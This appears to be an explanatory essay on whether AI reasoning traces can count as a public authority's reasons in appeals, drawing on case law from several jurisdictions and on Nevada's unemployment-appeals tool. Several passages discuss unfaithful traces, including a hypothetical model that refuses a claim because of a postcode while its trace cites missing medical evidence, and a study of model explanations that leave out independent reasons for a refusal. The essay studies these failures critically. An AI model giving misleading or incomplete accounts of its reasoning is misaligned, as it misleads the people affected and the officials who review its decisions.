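# Recorded AI reasoning as evidence in appeals against automated government decisions

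## Automated decisions, appeals and reasoning traces

Public bodies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as benefit claims and applications for visas, licences and permits. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make these decisions or to prepare them for an official. A person who loses can usually challenge the result before a tribunal, a court or a more senior official. To do that well, the person needs to know why the authority (the public body legally responsible for the decision) decided as it did. The authority normally explains its decision in a statement of reasons, most often in the decision letter.

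Some recent AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and an authority can store it with the rest of the file. A stored trace looks like a record of how the decision was made, written at the time. Whether an appeal body should treat it as one depends on both the law and how the models work.

In an invented case, a claimant resigns from a job on health grounds and applies for unemployment benefit. The authority, which processes claims with a language model, refuses on the ground that the claimant left work without good cause. The model's reasoning trace contains two grounds for this finding: that there is no medical evidence from before the resignation, and that the claimant never asked the employer for adjustments, such as lighter duties or shorter hours. The authority cites only the lack of medical evidence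 in its decision letter. But the file contains a doctor's note dated before the resignation.

So the only ground the claimant knows about is factually wrong, and another is recorded in a reasoning trace the claimant hasn't seen. The refusal rests on a mistake if only the letter counts. If the trace counts too, the authority can rely on the second ground, and the claimant has a new point to answer.

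### How a trace arises

Older kinds of software would have processed this claim without writing any reasoning. A fixed rule program applies conditions written in advance, such as refusing a claim if the claimant resigned and the field for good cause is empty. Anyone with the code and the file can retrace the steps. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), administrators can trace an unexpected result from a database query step by step, but the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

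A statistical risk score usually comes from machine learning, which finds patterns in existing data and applies them to new cases, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. For the invented claim, the output might be 0.82, an estimate of how likely the claim is to fail. The system produces no sentence about doctors or good cause, though analysts can try to work out afterwards which entries in the file raised the score.

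A language model produces sentences, one small piece at a time. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the sequence so far it computes one more token, adds that token to the end, and starts again with the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where S₀ is the input (here, the claim file and the authority's instructions), M is the model and ⊕ means "append". There is normally some random sampling in the choice of each token, so a second run on the same file can yield a different trace.

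The model produces the trace and the answer in this loop as one continuous output. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), a paper on training such models, describes a set-up in which special markers open and close the thinking, and the final solution follows the closing marker. According to *Mid-Think* (2026), the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models typically enclose their reasoning in this way. The markers make a trace easy to extract and store.

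Models learn to write traces largely through reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), rewarding correct final answers was enough to produce backtracking, self-questioning and the exploration of alternatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the method, treats the difficulty of supervising a great many tokens with one reward at the end as the main problem in training reasoning models. Such a reward reinforces whatever text helps the model reach a correct answer, whether or not that text accurately describes how the model got there.

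Levy and colleagues compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The person depends on these words because nothing else survives from one interval to the next. But a visitor who read them would miss any mental arithmetic that was never written down, and might misread private abbreviations. A model's tokens similarly carry what the next step needs, but they are not a log of what the earlier steps did. Levy and colleagues also give the example of a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence from the mathematics of counting. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to reach 42, but a reader of those five numbers cannot tell which computation produced them.

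The LSAT study is more hopeful, arguing that the trace reveals whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or reached it some other way. The whiteboard analogy shows that a trace can be useful to the model and still mislead a reader, but this does not refute the study's view. Only experiments can establish how often real traces mislead readers.

### Deciding and drafting

The facts of the invented case fit two arrangements. Under full automation, the model's answer is the decision, and the letter goes out without anyone looking at it. Under drafting, the model proposes an outcome and perhaps the wording, and an official adopts, changes or rejects the proposal. Nevada's tool for unemployment benefit appeals works this way.

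The distinction has legal consequences in the United Kingdom. Huq explains that since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has required safeguards when an authority makes a significant decision about someone by automated processing alone. The person has a right to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if the AI materially influenced the result, though the authority remains legally responsible for those decisions.

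Much depends on what the official actually does. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies document whether a human reviews every output, only flagged cases or none, and whether reviewers use the discretion they formally have. An official who approves drafts faster than anyone could read them is not checking them, even if the procedure manual provides for review. A real reviewer complicates the use of the trace as evidence. Perhaps an official read the draft refusal, thought the point about adjustments was a bad one, and signed on the medical evidence alone. That would explain the letter, but it would also mean that the trace contains a ground on which nobody at the authority relied.

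### The scale of government use

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the US president's budget office, compiles a public inventory of federal uses of AI from agencies' own reports. The 2025 edition, last updated in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "the principal basis" for an agency's decision or action. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445. Its entries include a call-centre voicebot and a tool for summarising clinical data, so the category covers much more than decisions on claims.

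FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the total includes planned, pilot and retired uses as well as active ones. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the number deployed or piloted as 1,818, about half the total. Growth is also hard to interpret. Government Executive reported a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings put the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total nearer 2,140. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reported, with no major change in actual use.

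Other uses are missing from the inventory. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial products instead of listing each one, unless the use is high-impact. Agencies also presumed 110 further uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not, often on the ground that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, pointed out in FedScoop that AI often informs a human, which makes it hard to tell what the principal basis is. Drafting tools are an obvious example of such a system.

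Another Brookings figure is probably more troubling for a claimant. Over 85% of the high-impact uses in deployment lack some of the risk information that OMB requires, which covers testing, monitoring and appeal processes. The headline totals do not separate models that write traces from older scoring tools. They also would not include the invented case if it arose in the United States, because the states administer unemployment benefit there. The inventory shows that AI is now common in government, but it shows little about how many refusals have a recorded trace.

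### Two kinds of challenge

How much a trace matters depends on the type of appeal. In a merits appeal, a tribunal or senior official decides the case afresh. It can read the doctor's note, hear the claimant and form its own view on whether there was good cause to resign. If it finds good cause, the claimant gets the benefit, whatever the model wrote. The tribunal can also ask about adjustments itself, so the authority does not need the trace to raise the point.

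The trace still has some use in preparing the appeal. Caputo observes that a form letter is often the only explanation people get, and that they commonly do not know why they lost or what evidence would help. Caputo proposes having AI write a letter for each case that names the missing evidence. In the invented case, such a letter, if it followed the trace, would at least have warned the claimant to expect a question about adjustments.

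Judicial review is a court's examination of whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In England, if the complaint is that the authority failed to make enough inquiries, Huq notes that the court steps in only where no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) summarises the United States cases as holding that a court judges an agency on the grounds it invoked when it acted. The court works mainly from the administrative record, which is the material that was before the agency at the time. Brandes also notes that inadequate reasons are a defect in their own right in European Union law, so a correct refusal of a benefit can be overturned because its reasons were inadequate. Because the court examines the authority's own grounds, a document that purports to contain them becomes important.

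### The argument for treating the trace as reasons

The argument that the trace can serve as the authority's reasons needs five premises:

1. The law asks for the grounds on which the authority actually took the decision.
2. The model's grounds are the authority's grounds.
3. The trace leaves out nothing that moved the model.
4. The answer depended on the written reasoning.
5. What reaches the appeal is the genuine and complete trace, and not, for example, another model's summary of it.

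Therefore the trace can stand as the reasons.

The closest published version of this argument is Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, a post about the US Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which federal courts review agencies. Ping considers whether agencies could meet their duty to explain themselves by prompting a model to set out its steps. Ping argues that the explanation would have to match the process the model actually followed, because under the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision agencies generally cannot defend a choice with justifications they thought of later. Ping doubts that the technique is reliable enough yet. Ping also moves from the agency's grounds to the model's steps without separately defending that move, which is the second premise. The premise seems harmless when a decision is fully automated, but much less so when an official signs it.

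The premises about omission and dependence can each hold without the other. Suppose the word "resigned" in the file had already settled the outcome, so the model would have refused this claim whatever it wrote. The trace might mention the resignation and everything else relevant, but the answer would still not depend on the trace. Or suppose the answer did depend on the two written grounds, but the claimant's postcode was also decisive and never appeared in the text. The trace would then omit something the claimant would very much want to know.

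Some legal scholars reject the idea that a trace leaves nothing out. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) objects that methods such as reading a model's chain of thought are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons for its outputs. Caputo goes further, arguing that the "reasons" for an AI decision exist, if anywhere, in activation patterns, the numerical states inside the network, which people cannot at present interpret. That seems too quick a dismissal of traces. The written tokens feed into every later step, so part of what determines the answer may well pass through the words, though how large a part is an empirical question.

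If any one premise fails, the argument fails, but the trace may still be evidence. Evidence only has to make some fact more or less likely, whereas a statement of reasons has to give the grounds for which the authority is accountable. The line in the trace about missing medical evidence, when compared with the doctor's note, suggests that the note either never reached the model or had no effect on it. A tribunal could draw that inference even if it declined to accept the trace as the authority's reasons and doubted much of the rest of it.

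## What the duty to give reasons requires

The argument's first premise is that the law requires the authority to give the grounds on which it actually took the decision. But lawyers use "reasons" in several senses. A court may want an adequate justification, meaning grounds that support the outcome in law and on the evidence. It may want a true account of why the authority decided as it did. Or it may want the claimant to have enough information to challenge the decision, such as which findings to dispute and what evidence to send.

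A decision letter can meet one of these demands and fail another. In the invented case, the official may have sincerely believed there was no medical evidence from before the resignation. The letter would then be a true account of the official's reasoning but a bad justification for the decision, because the doctor's note was in the file.

Stated reasons can also be adequate but false. Suppose an official refuses a claim on a coin toss, then writes a letter that applies the right legal test, deals with every document and reaches a conclusion that a careful colleague might also have reached. The claimant knows exactly which points to contest, but the letter gives a false account of why the claim failed. If the law requires true reasons, a court should quash the refusal, but if it requires only adequate ones, the letter is sufficient. Most courts take a middle course. They presume that the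 stated reasons are the real ones, but differ over what a claimant must prove to rebut that presumption.

### United States

The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC let other preferred shares convert into stock of the new company, but not the ones the managers had bought. It found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price, but it ruled that principles of equity already laid down by the courts forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court held that those principles did not forbid them. The SEC also defended its order by citing its special experience of reorganisations. The Court said that the case would have looked very different if the SEC had acted on that experience,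 but it had not, and a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

The Court looked only at the SEC's own opinion to find the basis of the SEC's action, although those words seem to require the true cause of the decision. *Chenery* bars an agency from replacing its stated grounds with better ones, but it does not provide for checking those grounds against what the officials really thought. The coin-tosser's letter would therefore satisfy *Chenery*.

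In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the quality of an agency's stated reasons. The road safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it had come to doubt the seatbelts, without considering whether to require airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to its choice. Its action normally fails if, among other things, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Courts will not supply a reason the agency left out, but they will uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably work out the agency's reasoning. The refusal in the invented case would probably fail this test even without the trace, because the doctor's note contradicts the letter.

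In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered when an agency may add to its reasons for a decision. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended a programme that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Her only ground was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and gave three reasons, only the first of which had appeared in Duke's memorandum. The Court refused to consider the other two. An agency may explain its original reason more fully, or it may take a new decision for new reasons if it follows the procedure for doing so, but it may not add new reasons to the old decision.

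Lawyers call such additions post hoc rationalisations, meaning grounds that an authority offers after a decision but did not base the decision on. Justice Kavanaugh objected that the rule restricted only what an agency's lawyers could argue in court, not what the agency itself could say. Chief Justice Roberts answered for the majority that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". A rule about timing does not catch the coin-tosser, who sends the flawless reasons with the refusal.

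In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a stated reason as false. The Commerce Secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, but they contained no sign that he was then interested in that Act. Commerce officials had approached two other government offices about requesting the question before the Secretary personally asked the Attorney General to do so. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and it upheld an order sending the decision back to the Secretary.

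The Court started from a strong presumption in the government's favour. Judges ordinarily look only at the agency's explanation and the existing administrative record, and they do not reject a stated reason because the agency may also have had unstated ones. They can inquire into officials' thinking only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". In this case, the judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which the government had agreed to add to an incomplete record.

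Deciding a claim by coin toss is plainly improper, so a court could act on a colleague's testimony or a message in which the official joked about it. But claimants often need evidence from the authority's files to get those files searched. One refused benefit claim is unlikely to produce 12,000 pages.

Lawyers also disagree about whether courts should look for pretext at all. Justice Thomas, writing for three dissenting justices, objected that the Court had for the first time struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an adequate rationale. Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that the best reading of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not forbid pretextual explanations. Eidelson (2021) reads the census and deportation rulings together in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*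 as forcing a government to defend its real choices in public, where voters can respond. Eidelson, who acted for some of the challengers in the deportation case, thinks some objections to this approach are serious but defends its central idea. Political accountability explains the census ruling much better than it would explain a search for pretext in one person's unemployment claim, because few voters will hear about that claim.

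The American duty to give reasons may weaken. Pierce (2026) warns in *Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the strong version is hard to reconcile with the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the six Republican-appointed justices stress that they adhere to statutory text. The Regulatory Review's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) urges the Supreme Court to keep it.

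### England

English courts have written far more about whether a decision letter is clear enough than about whether it is honest. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning inspector had allowed a woman in serious ill health to stay in a mobile home on protected land. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis, but the House of Lords thought the reasons clear and ample. In the Lords' summary of the law, reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and explain the conclusions on the main disputed issues. They can be brief and need not mention every consideration. A court will not readily infer from a gap that the decision-maker made a legal error, and a challenge succeeds only if the poor reasons have caused the challenger substantial prejudice.

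The judgment also quotes an earlier test, under which a letter is inadequate if it leaves "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what the decision-maker decided and why. Judges apply the test by reading the letter in a straightforward way, so the coin-tosser's letter would pass even though it doesn't give the true reason. The claimant would have to bring a different complaint, such as irrationality or reliance on an irrelevant consideration, and support it with evidence from outside the letter. Public authorities owe the court a duty of candour in judicial review, so an official who remembered the coin would have to disclose it. Without that disclosure or a witness, the presumption would hold.

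In *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov* (1995), the council itself gave the court evidence that its stated reasons were not the real ones. It had refused housing to a man who had moved from Greece, finding that he had made himself homeless intentionally. According to the case summary, an affidavit for the council then said that the true reasons differed from those in the decision letter, and that the man had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal would not let the council change its reasons. Local Government Lawyer quotes the rule that courts may admit evidence "to elucidate or, exceptionally, correct or add to the reasons", but only with caution.

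That caution can exclude evidence that a judge believes. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a parish council's challenge to the approval of 25 houses under a policy that allowed "no more than about 12". The formal reasons treated the scheme as complying with the policy. The trial judge accepted the planning authority's evidence that every member of its committee had known that the scheme did not comply, but the Court of Appeal held the authority to its official record. CASCAIDr (2017), a community interest company that advises on social care law, concludes from *Northamptonshire County Council, ex parte W* (1998) that a court will not automatically admit late reasons even when it is confident that they are the original ones, although the court in that case did admit them.

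These cases are hard to reconcile with the first premise because they show that the aim of English law is not simply to establish the true grounds. In practice, the authority must stand by the grounds it gave, even if a judge has found the true ones, partly so that the claimant can rely on the decision letter when deciding whether to sue.

### Australia, Canada and the European Union

Australia has the clearest requirement that decision-makers give a true account of their reasoning. In *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013), the High Court held that a panel of doctors giving an opinion on a worker's neck injury had to set out the actual reasoning that led to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the opinion involved an error of law. The panel did not have to explain why it had not reached some other doctor's opinion. The High Court was interpreting a Victorian statute,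 so the duty may differ under other legislation.

On this test the coin-tosser has failed to give reasons, because the letter describes reasoning that nobody followed. But an Australian court also begins with the written statement. In *Minister for Immigration v Yusuf* (2001), the High Court held that when a tribunal must set out the findings it considers material, a court may infer that the tribunal thought an unmentioned matter immaterial. The claimant needs other evidence to show that a stated finding played no part in the decision, and officials can be honestly mistaken about their own reasons.

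In Canada, *Canada v Vavilov* (2019) requires an administrative decision to rest on a coherent and rational chain of analysis, which courts look for in the reasons, read with the record. *Words, words, words … are not enough to constitute reasons* (Livingstone and Konkin, 2022) describes how the Alberta Court of Appeal applied this rule to a tax dispute about a potato-processing plant. The assessment board had given no reasons on two of nine disputed issues and sparse ones on the rest. The court ordered a new hearing because the parties could not see how the board had reached its conclusions. Canadian courts presume that the decision-maker followed the analysis in its reasons, and a claimant who disputes this would normally have to prove something like bad faith or an improper purpose. Ordinary reasonableness review would therefore not catch the coin-tosser, whose reasons contain an excellent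 chain of analysis.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes this duty part of the right to good administration. Both provisions apply to the EU's own institutions, but national authorities owe a comparable duty under general principles when they apply EU law. The Court of Justice requires the statement to show clearly and unequivocally the reasoning the institution followed, so that the person affected can understand the measure and the court can review it. The Court considers separately whether the reasons are correct.

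A claimant who alleges that an EU institution hid its real reason can plead misuse of powers. The claimant needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution acted solely or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. A decision made by coin toss fits this ground badly, because tossing a coin serves no hidden purpose. The duty to examine each case carefully and impartially would be a better basis for the challenge, but the claimant would still have to prove the toss.

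A single coin toss leaves almost no evidence, but repeated tosses would show up as inconsistent decisions. Suppose the official decided ten pairs of nearly identical claims this way. Each pair has a one in two chance of matching outcomes, so the chance that all ten pairs match is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A claimants' organisation that collected the letters could therefore expose the practice even though each letter was flawless by itself. This kind of proof is hard to assemble because appeals usually deal with one claimant at a time.

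The first premise thus fairly describes how several courts, especially in Australia, word the duty, but it describes their practice much less well. Unless a claimant has unusual evidence, courts accept the authority's stated grounds as its actual grounds and ask whether those grounds are good enough.

### Fidelity to the model's process

Ping argues that the American standards require more than this from an AI tool. Besides fidelity to the process the model actually followed, Ping expects decisions that fit the evidence, and explanations detailed enough for a person or another model to replicate the result, at least in theory.

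The evidence requirement follows readily from *State Farm*. The replication requirement goes further than that case, which lets a court uphold a decision if it can discern how the agency reached it. Ping relies on *Chenery* for the fidelity requirement, but the case supports it less than it first appears to. The SEC lost because its opinion did not state a ground that could sustain its order, and the Court never asked whether the opinion matched the commissioners' private thinking.

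Suppose a model refuses a claim because of the claimant's postcode but writes a trace about missing medical evidence, and the authority copies the medical point into its refusal letter. The explanation has no fidelity in Ping's sense, but the rule against post hoc rationalisation doesn't exclude it, because the authority gave that reason when it acted.

The census case supports Ping's view better. In that case, the Supreme Court wrote that the duty to explain exists so that agencies offer "genuine justifications". But a pretext usually involves someone who knows the real reason and conceals it. An authority that passes on a model's inaccurate explanation in good faith conceals nothing and may not know the explanation is wrong. A court would have to extend the doctrine to cover that situation.

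There is a reasonable argument that a court might check a model's stated reasons more readily than an official's. The Court justified its usual restraint by saying that inquiring into executive motives intrudes substantially on another branch of government, and running tests on a model is less intrusive than questioning a cabinet secretary under oath. Ping's standard would then apply more strictly to models than to officials. None of these rulings concerned an AI system, so this remains a proposal about how the law could develop.

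Where the law requires only adequate reasons, it matters less whether they faithfully describe how the decision was made. An English court applying *Porter* or a Canadian court applying *Vavilov* could accept a well-organised and otherwise accurate letter that misdescribed what had happened inside the model. The misdescription would matter under *Wingfoot* if the model's reasoning counts as the decision-maker's.

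### A correct reason with no way out

A letter can be true and adequate and still not show the person how to get a different outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone makes the family ineligible. Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, correctly explains that the assets are too high. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

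In this study, fixed rules made all the decisions and the language models only explained them, so Arunkumar V could check each explanation exactly. The study used seven rule systems. Four control access to computer systems, and the other three are simplified versions of the federal rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. Each system supplied 30 refusals with a single sufficient reason and 30 with several, for a total of 420. Twenty models produced 141,750 explanations under various instructions. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, but not what the person was asking for, could turn the refusal into an approval.

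The test has a simple mathematical form. Let R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal, leaving out the facts that define the request itself. Let C be the set of cited facts that the person may change. The explanation passes if and only if

C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

An explanation has to cite at least one fact from every independent reason. In the housing example, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ contains only the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets fails because it leaves out R₂.

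This failure was common. In six of the seven rule systems, for at least 95% of refusals with several reasons, fixing the problem behind any single reason would still have left the person refused. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one correct reason, 37% left the person facing another refusal. For refusals with several reasons, checking whether an explanation cited a true reason did not help identify the bad explanations. The check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 for small models' explanations of refusals with a single reason.

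When a refusal had several reasons, the smallest models gave a usable explanation in 23% to 70% of cases and the most capable models in 92% to 99%. The most capable group averaged 84% when four or more independent reasons applied. Adding an instruction to name every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of 14 weaker models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

The study sampled possible combinations of facts rather than real cases, so the 37% does not estimate how many real letters mislead people. The study also relied on another language model to extract the cited facts from the explanations, although a human check of 200 explanations agreed with that model's pass-or-fail verdict 95% of the time. The test is also lenient, since an explanation can pass without telling the person what to change. When Arunkumar V asked three of the models for concrete advice and applied it exactly as written,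 the advice led to approval in only 17% to 21% of cases.

Appeals differ from fresh applications because the claimant often wants to dispute a finding, not change the underlying fact. The same logic still applies, because disproving one finding won't overturn a refusal that another finding supports on its own. English planning law already recognises part of this concern. The examples of substantial prejudice quoted in *Porter* include a refusal so poorly explained that the developer cannot judge the prospects of an alternative application.

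### Relying on the unstated ground

In the invented case, the doctor's note disproves the only ground in the letter. The authority might then want to defend the refusal on the other ground in the trace, that the claimant never asked the employer for adjustments. It can do so in a merits appeal if the claimant has a fair chance to answer, but this is much harder in judicial review.

Under the rules for American federal agencies, the authority's best argument is that the model wrote the trace before the letter went out, so nobody invented the adjustments ground to win the lawsuit. If the trace is part of the administrative record, the authority could add that *Chenery* refers to the grounds that "the record discloses". A state's own law would govern an actual unemployment claim, and it may differ from the federal rules.

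But in *Regents* the Court framed the rule around "the reasons it gave when it acted", and the authority did not give the adjustments ground to anyone. Its letter gave lack of medical evidence as the reason for refusal. The authority may elaborate on that reason, perhaps by explaining which documents the model had treated as medical evidence, but a failure to ask for shorter hours is a different reason. The authority would have a stronger case if its letter had referred to the trace and enclosed it, since the Court checked whether Nielsen's added reasons appeared in the legal analysis Duke had relied on.

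An English court would probably reach the same result. In *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), the judge strongly discouraged a planning inspector's witness statement as a "backdoor second decision letter", and said that a court should first interpret the decision letter without the statement. A stored trace is less suspect than a statement written for litigation. In *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), the High Court said the relevant factors included whether the late reasons are clearly the original ones and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards. A stored trace carries little risk of later composition, but if an official signed the letter, it does not clearly show the original reasons, because the official may have read the point about adjustments and rejected it.

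Under the Australian test, if the adjustments ground was part of the actual path of reasoning, the authority left it out of the statement that was supposed to set out that path. If it was not, the authority should not rely on it. The Court of Justice generally expects an EU institution to give its reasons with the decision, and does not let it supply them for the first time in court. In Canada, a court applying *Vavilov* may read reasons in the light of the record, but may not replace a failed ground with its own justification. The trace could help explain an obscure sentence about the medical evidence, but the letter has no sentence about adjustments for it to explain.

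The authority would still usually have a simple remedy. It could withdraw the refusal or lose in court, and then decide the claim again on the adjustments ground. Much like the family with the house, the claimant would have disproved the stated reason only to receive another refusal. If the letter had given both grounds, the claimant could have answered them together, perhaps by sending the doctor's note along with an email asking the employer for shorter hours.

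## Whose reasons count when an official signs

The argument's second premise is that the model's grounds are the authority's grounds. This is easy to accept if an official read the trace, agreed with it and signed the refusal for the reasons it contains. But the official may have rejected part of the trace, seen only the draft letter, or signed without reading anything.

### Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals

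Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation has hired Google to supply a tool that drafts rulings in unemployment benefit appeals. A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, first holds a hearing. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool then uses the transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee reviews the draft ruling and signs it if it seems right. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes a press report that a referee who disagrees must revise the draft, and that the department will then investigate the discrepancy. The investigation may well improve the tool, but it also makes agreeing with the draft easier than revising it.

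*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reported that Nevada hoped to cut the work on a ruling from three hours to five minutes. Those five minutes cover only the tool's part. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, human review can add 10 to 30 minutes, and referees without the tool take from 10 minutes to several hours. A three-hour appeal would then take 15 to 35 minutes, a saving of 81% to 92%, but a ten-minute appeal would take longer than before.

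Accounts of the tool's progress conflict. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reported that the process was four times quicker. But in March 2026 the department was still preparing to introduce the tool "in the coming weeks", after testing it on old appeals, so the earlier figures can hardly describe routine use. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, later wrote in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that the department had rolled the tool out, but he gave no results from live cases.

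In the tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. The department's director said staff had fixed both problems. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct in nine cases out of ten, as judged by state workers. A tool that skips documents could easily miss the doctor's note in the invented case, and the referee is supposed to catch that in review.

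Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* carried a warning that the time savings depend on a very cursory review. This seems right for short appeals but too strong for long ones, where half an hour of checking would still save a lot of time. A more general worry is automation bias. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) adopts two psychologists' definition of it as a tendency to use a machine's cues as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information. Driscoll adds that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will look like a bottleneck in a process designed for speed.

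Neither the department's account nor The Nevada Independent's report mentions a stored reasoning trace. If the tool does produce one, the grounds recorded in it could differ from the referee's even when the outcome is the same, because the referee heard the witnesses and the model had only a transcript.

### Whether a person has to do the reasoning

Pasquale, a law professor, argues that in many cases a responsible human should work out the reasons for a decision as well as sign them. Pasquale exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, such as ticketing a driver filmed running a red light, but thinks such cases are relatively rare.

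An obvious objection is that judges and officials have long signed drafts written by clerks. Pasquale replies that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have some experience of, while a model merely predicts the next token. This is not very convincing, because the way a system produces text does not settle how good its analysis is, and a bored clerk can also draft without empathy. Pasquale's better reply is that the law sometimes requires the decision-maker to engage with a person's own submissions, whether a clerk or a model summarized them.

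The main Australian authority is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). A minister had to consider representations about a proposed bridge to Hindmarsh Island and about land that Aboriginal women held sacred, but he relied on a summary of the key ones. Justice Burchett held that the minister could have help finding out what the representations contained, but had to evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the material. By that standard, an official who read only the model's draft has not considered the claim, even if the draft was good.

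In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court applied this duty to a minister who had cancelled two men's visas. The papers ran to more than 700 pages, and the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both cases. The court held that this was too short for the "active intellectual process" the law required, and it could reach that conclusion from the timing without knowing what the minister had been thinking.

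The High Court has since warned, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), that phrases like "active intellectual process" can tempt judges to reopen the merits of a decision, but it still expected decision-makers to read, understand and evaluate what people send them. *Tickner* and *Carrascalao* also concerned powers that ministers exercised personally, so a court might expect less of an official handling routine benefit claims.

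Samaha, another American law professor, defends some rubber-stamping. In passages quoted by Pasquale, he argues that it can produce good decisions without using too many resources, or be a second-best response to legal constraints and overwork. If a specialist's recommendations are usually better than the signer's own judgement, close review may waste time and introduce mistakes. But this defence tends to support the second premise. When the signer sensibly defers to the drafter, the decision's soundness depends on the drafter's reasons, so a court checking the decision should examine them.

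Samaha doubts that "thoughtfulness audits" could police rubber-stamping, because it is hard to define and verify, and audits cost money. Software makes some of the verification cheaper by logging when an official opened each document, but a log cannot show whether the official thought about it.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer is informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply a product of the system's output. A person's presence alone is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Pasquale notes that British and Australian courts, under a doctrine American law lacks, may be able to intervene when an official relies too heavily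 on technology and exercises no discretion.

### Decisions without a mental process

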